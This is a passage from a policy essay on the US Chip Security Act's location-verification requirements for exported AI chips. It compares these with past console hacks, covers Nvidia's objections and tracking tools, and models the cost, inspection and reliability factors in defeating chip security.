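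Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval on 3 December. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) quotes a report that he had not signalled support for the measures before. A day later, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) said the full defence bill could appear within days. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, so the Act will probably become law, though the final wording may differ from earlier drafts.

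Those drafts became looser over time. A version that the House Rules Committee (2025) received in August 2025 would have required every exported chip to have a mechanism for verifying its location. *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026), offered in June 2026, would instead require reliable verification of whether someone has illegally diverted a chip. Under this text, the Commerce Department could accept regular audits, statements from a trusted American company that still controls the chips, or timed replies to a server. The June text also says that the final rule *may include* a duty to report signs of tampering, where the March version said *includes*.

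The June text also says that it does not direct the department to require a kill switch, a geofence (which would stop a chip from working outside an approved area) or physical changes to the hardware for location checks. The Act would therefore not require CNAS's operating licence.

This makes the comparison with consoles less direct. Modifying an Xbox let it do something it otherwise could not, but under the Act a smuggled chip would work even if nobody broke its protection. It would fail its next location check, and the exporter might have to report it missing. A smuggler would need a technical attack only to fake the chip's location.

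The deadlines are long. If the Act becomes law in December 2026, the first requirements would be due by December 2027. The department would have until December 2028 to assess stronger mechanisms, and up to two more years to require them. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, compared the March text with the original and found that the first deadline had moved from 180 days to a year. Rehman has no legal training and calls the post lightly researched, but readers can check the dates in the drafts.

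### What Nvidia objects to

In August 2025 Nvidia said its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors". It argued that these would give hackers a way in and that no secret backdoor is a good one (Export Compliance Daily, *Nvidia opposes potential kill switch feature in exported chips*, 2025).

Consoles provide some support for the first argument. Microsoft's factory start-up connection, the Xbox 360's factory setting and the recovery mode in Nvidia's own Tegra X1 were all privileged routes that the makers had built for themselves, and hackers used each of them to get into a console. Those hackers were attacking machines they owned, whereas Nvidia fears that outsiders will attack its customers. But a badly designed override could help either group.

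The second argument does not apply to most of the proposals, because a licence that the manufacturer documents and the buyer agrees to is not secret. CNAS says its plan needs neither hidden monitoring nor insecure backdoors. But because chips stop working when their licences are not renewed, an outage at the licensing service or an attack on it could shut down honest customers' machines. Longer licences reduce that risk but give smugglers more time to use a chip before its licence expires.

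In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the Act's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a physicist and congressman who cosponsored the Act, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that tracking was feasible. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) notes that the representatives put nothing in writing and that Nvidia did not respond to requests for confirmation.

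Nvidia's products are better evidence. In December 2025, the company announced location-tracking software for data-centre GPUs and stressed that it had no kill switch, according to Mujtaba's *NVIDIA's Latest Software Service Tracks GPU Location*. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that Nvidia went further on 30 November 2026, saying it would require neoclouds (newer companies that rent out GPUs) outside the United States to use its free Fleet Intelligence tool. The tool uses data from the servers and the delay in their communications, and covers more than 100,000 GPUs, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026).

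Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) says Nvidia gave no start date. It cites an estimate by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, that location checks of this kind are accurate to about 20 miles at best. An error of 20 miles is too large to tell Singapore from the Malaysian city across the strait, but small enough to tell either from China, which is more than a thousand miles away.

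Fleet Intelligence shows that Nvidia can track chips whose owners cooperate. It is weak evidence that Nvidia could track chips whose owners don't, because the owner controls the server that the tool runs on. Console makers stopped trusting that kind of software long ago, which is why Microsoft put the Xbox One's security processor inside the main chip.

### What the two kinds of owner have in common

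Like a console owner, the owner of an AI chip can open it in private, buy spares and keep trying for years. Lu ruined nine motherboards while extracting the PlayStation Vita's keys and spent less than $1,000. Nine AI chips at $30,000 each would cost $270,000, which most hobbyists couldn't afford but a large company could. If a maker uses the same start-up code in its consumer products, attackers may also be able to practise on those cheaper products, and the AI chip will probably have any flaw they find in that code.

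All chips of one model have the same boot ROM code, even if the factory gives each one different keys. A mistake like the one in the early Switch's Nvidia chip would leave them all vulnerable for as long as people used them, unless the maker could persuade or force owners to replace them.

Locks on AI chips and consoles need to last for different lengths of time, though. If an AI chip is worth running for about five years, a lock as strong as the Xbox One's would outlast it. A lock that lasted twelve months, as the Xbox 360's did before hackers broke its hypervisor, would protect the chip for only a fifth of that time.

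Console hackers usually published what they found, and often told the maker first. That let makers correct later units and ban some of the people who used the method. A state that broke the locks on an AI chip would have strong reason to keep its method secret, so the manufacturer might go on selling the faulty design and regulators might go on trusting the chip's reports. However, a secret method would not spread to every other smuggler the way published console hacks spread among owners.

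### What an attack costs per chip

The Chip Security Act would have the Commerce Department estimate what it would cost to defeat these mechanisms on a large scale. A simple model shows what such an estimate depends on. Let

- *F* be the one-off cost of developing an attack
- *m* be the cost of applying it to each device
- *v* be what an unlocked device is worth to an owner who could not otherwise use it
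- *N* be the number of devices

The attack pays when the total value is greater than the total cost:

*vN* > *F* + *mN*

If *v* is greater than *m*, this is the same as *N* > *F* / (*v* − *m*). If *m* is greater than *v*, the attacker loses money on every device, so no number of devices is enough.

The figures below are invented for illustration. Developing the attack costs $1 million in every case. An unlocked console is worth $300, and an unlocked AI chip $30,000. When every unit shares a secret, the attacker extracts it once and then spends $20 on each device. When every unit has its own key, each extraction costs $2,000 in labour and equipment. In the last column, a new licence or a forced update ends the attack after three months, a twentieth of the chip's five-year useful life, so unlocking the chip is worth only $1,500.

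| Devices needed before the attack pays | $300 console | $30,000 chip | $30,000 chip, unlocked for three months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared secret (*m* = $20) | 3,572 | 34 | 676 |
| Per-device key (*m* = $2,000) | Never pays | 36 | Never pays |

Giving every console its own key defeats the attack, because nobody will spend $2,000 to unlock a $300 console. On the AI chip, the same defence raises the threshold only from 34 chips to 36. A per-device key would protect the chip by itself only if it cost about $30,000 to extract.

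Expiry alone does not stop the attack either, since someone with 676 chips that share a secret could still profit. If each chip also has its own key, the attacker would have to pay $2,000 per chip for three months' use worth $1,500. The two defences therefore work much better together, provided that the attacker cannot permanently switch off the licence check and get the full $30,000 again.

The chip's high value also helps the manufacturer. A $300 protective mesh would double the cost of a $300 console but add only 1 per cent to the cost of a $30,000 chip. False alarms would add to the cost. If the mesh wrongly disabled one chip in 1,000 each year, a customer with 100,000 chips would lose 100 a year, worth $3 million.

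The model leaves out what the owner paid for the chip. For someone who still has to buy the chips they unlock, *v* should be only the profit above the purchase price. If a smuggler buys a chip for $30,000 and can sell it in China for $40,000, *v* is $10,000. With per-device keys, the smuggler would break even at 125 chips instead of 36. A state may want the chips for military reasons and accept a loss, in which case the model shows only how much the state would have to spend.

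Ten million consoles at $300 each are worth $3 billion, as are 100,000 AI chips at $30,000 each. The consoles belong to ten million people, most of whom would never pay towards research into an attack. Console hackers got around this by working for free and publishing their results. A few companies might own all the AI chips, and any of them could fund the research alone. The cost of developing an attack may be falling for both groups, now that hackers use AI.

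### Records, inspections and large clusters

A console maker sells to tens of millions of people and cannot visit their homes. Far fewer customers buy AI chips in large numbers, and the June text would allow the Commerce Department to keep a record of each chip's location and current user. Rehman wants that record to be compulsory. One technical reason to agree is that a regulator with a list would expect one answer from each chip, so a stolen key could be used to hide only the chip it came from. By contrast, the key stolen from an Intel server in 2025 could be used to vouch for any number of machines. With a list, someone hiding 1,000 diverted chips would have to extract 1,000 keys.

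Inspectors can also look for damage. Suppose a site has altered one chip in 20, and the alterations leave visible marks. If inspectors examine 60 chips at random, the chance that they find at least one altered chip is 1 − 0.95^60, or about 95 per cent. If only one chip in 100 is altered, the chance falls to 45 per cent, and inspectors would have to examine about 300 chips to raise it to 95 per cent again. Rehman points out that the Act describes audits as "periodic", which need not mean random. With enough warning, an owner could replace the altered chips with borrowed ones. If an owner refuses to admit inspectors, tamper evidence is useless, and only resistance to the attack itself helps.

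The first buyer of a chip may not be its user. Mollman describes lawmakers' concern that Chinese companies get restricted chips through intermediaries in Southeast Asia, or use them remotely. A chip rented over the internet stays in its approved building, so it passes every location check without any tampering. Better tamper resistance would not prevent such rentals, so Congress has to deal with them by other means. Faisal reports that another of the three bills, the AI Overwatch Act, is aimed at them.

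Owners of large clusters also need reliability, which mattered little to console hackers. An Xbox 360 that crashed once a month after modification was only a nuisance. If an alteration made each of 10,000 AI chips fail once a month while they were training one model together, a chip would fail somewhere in the cluster every 4.3 minutes on average. Training software can save its progress and restart, but it can hardly do so that often. If each altered chip failed only once in five years, the interval would be 4.4 hours, which is tolerable.

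Having to repeat an attack at every start is less of an obstacle than it seems. At the Xbox One's odds and one try a second, a single device takes 2.8 hours on average. With equipment on every chip, the owner can attack all 10,000 at the same time, and the slowest takes about 27 hours on average. The owner then has to keep the cluster running, because repeating the attack after a power cut takes another day. Many uses are also less demanding than training. A company that only wants to run a finished model may need a single server with eight chips, and can switch to another server if one fails.

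Owners of big clusters also depend on the manufacturer for software updates, replacement parts and future orders. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* reports that cloud providers must join Nvidia's monitoring programme to qualify for official partner status. Withholding that status, like a console maker's ban from online play, penalises people who value the service. A buyer who obtained chips illegally has already given up most of that support, so has less to lose.

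### Is a lock that can be broken worth having?

Supporters can argue that governance hardware could be worth having even if it does not stop every attacker. At present a smuggler can buy chips through a front company and move them without any technical skill. If hiding the move required a laboratory, months of work and a separate operation on each chip, many smugglers would give up, and those who continued would move fewer chips. This argument is strongest for location checks on chips in countries that admit inspectors, because the check then only has to show inspectors where to look.

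The sceptics' best reply is that a chip with a forged location report doesn't raise questions the way a missing chip does. If officials rely on the reports to reduce inspections or approve riskier exports, an undetected break could leave them worse off than having no reports. The danger is real because the June draft calls for recommendations on exporting protected chips to more countries, and CNAS suggests relaxing export rules in return for better security features. Supporters can reasonably answer that officials should keep inspecting and relax the rules only after attackers have tested the hardware, but this would sacrifice some of the savings that make governance hardware attractive.

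An international treaty would need more secure hardware than export control does. A few hundred smuggled chips may not matter much to American policy, but a state that secretly unlocked a large cluster could gain an advantage over every country that kept to the treaty. That state would own the buildings, control the police and perhaps employ people who had designed similar chips. Sceptics have good grounds to doubt that any chip could resist such an owner for years. Supporters would also have to rely on inspections, and on making it too large an operation to alter thousands of chips in secret.

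CNAS recommends a public prize for anyone who finds weaknesses in the security features of today's AI chips. The prize would have to be large, because a method that unlocked 1,000 AI chips worth $30,000 each would be worth up to $30 million to a smuggler. That is 600 times the $50,000 Sony paid for a bug in the PlayStation 5's hypervisor.
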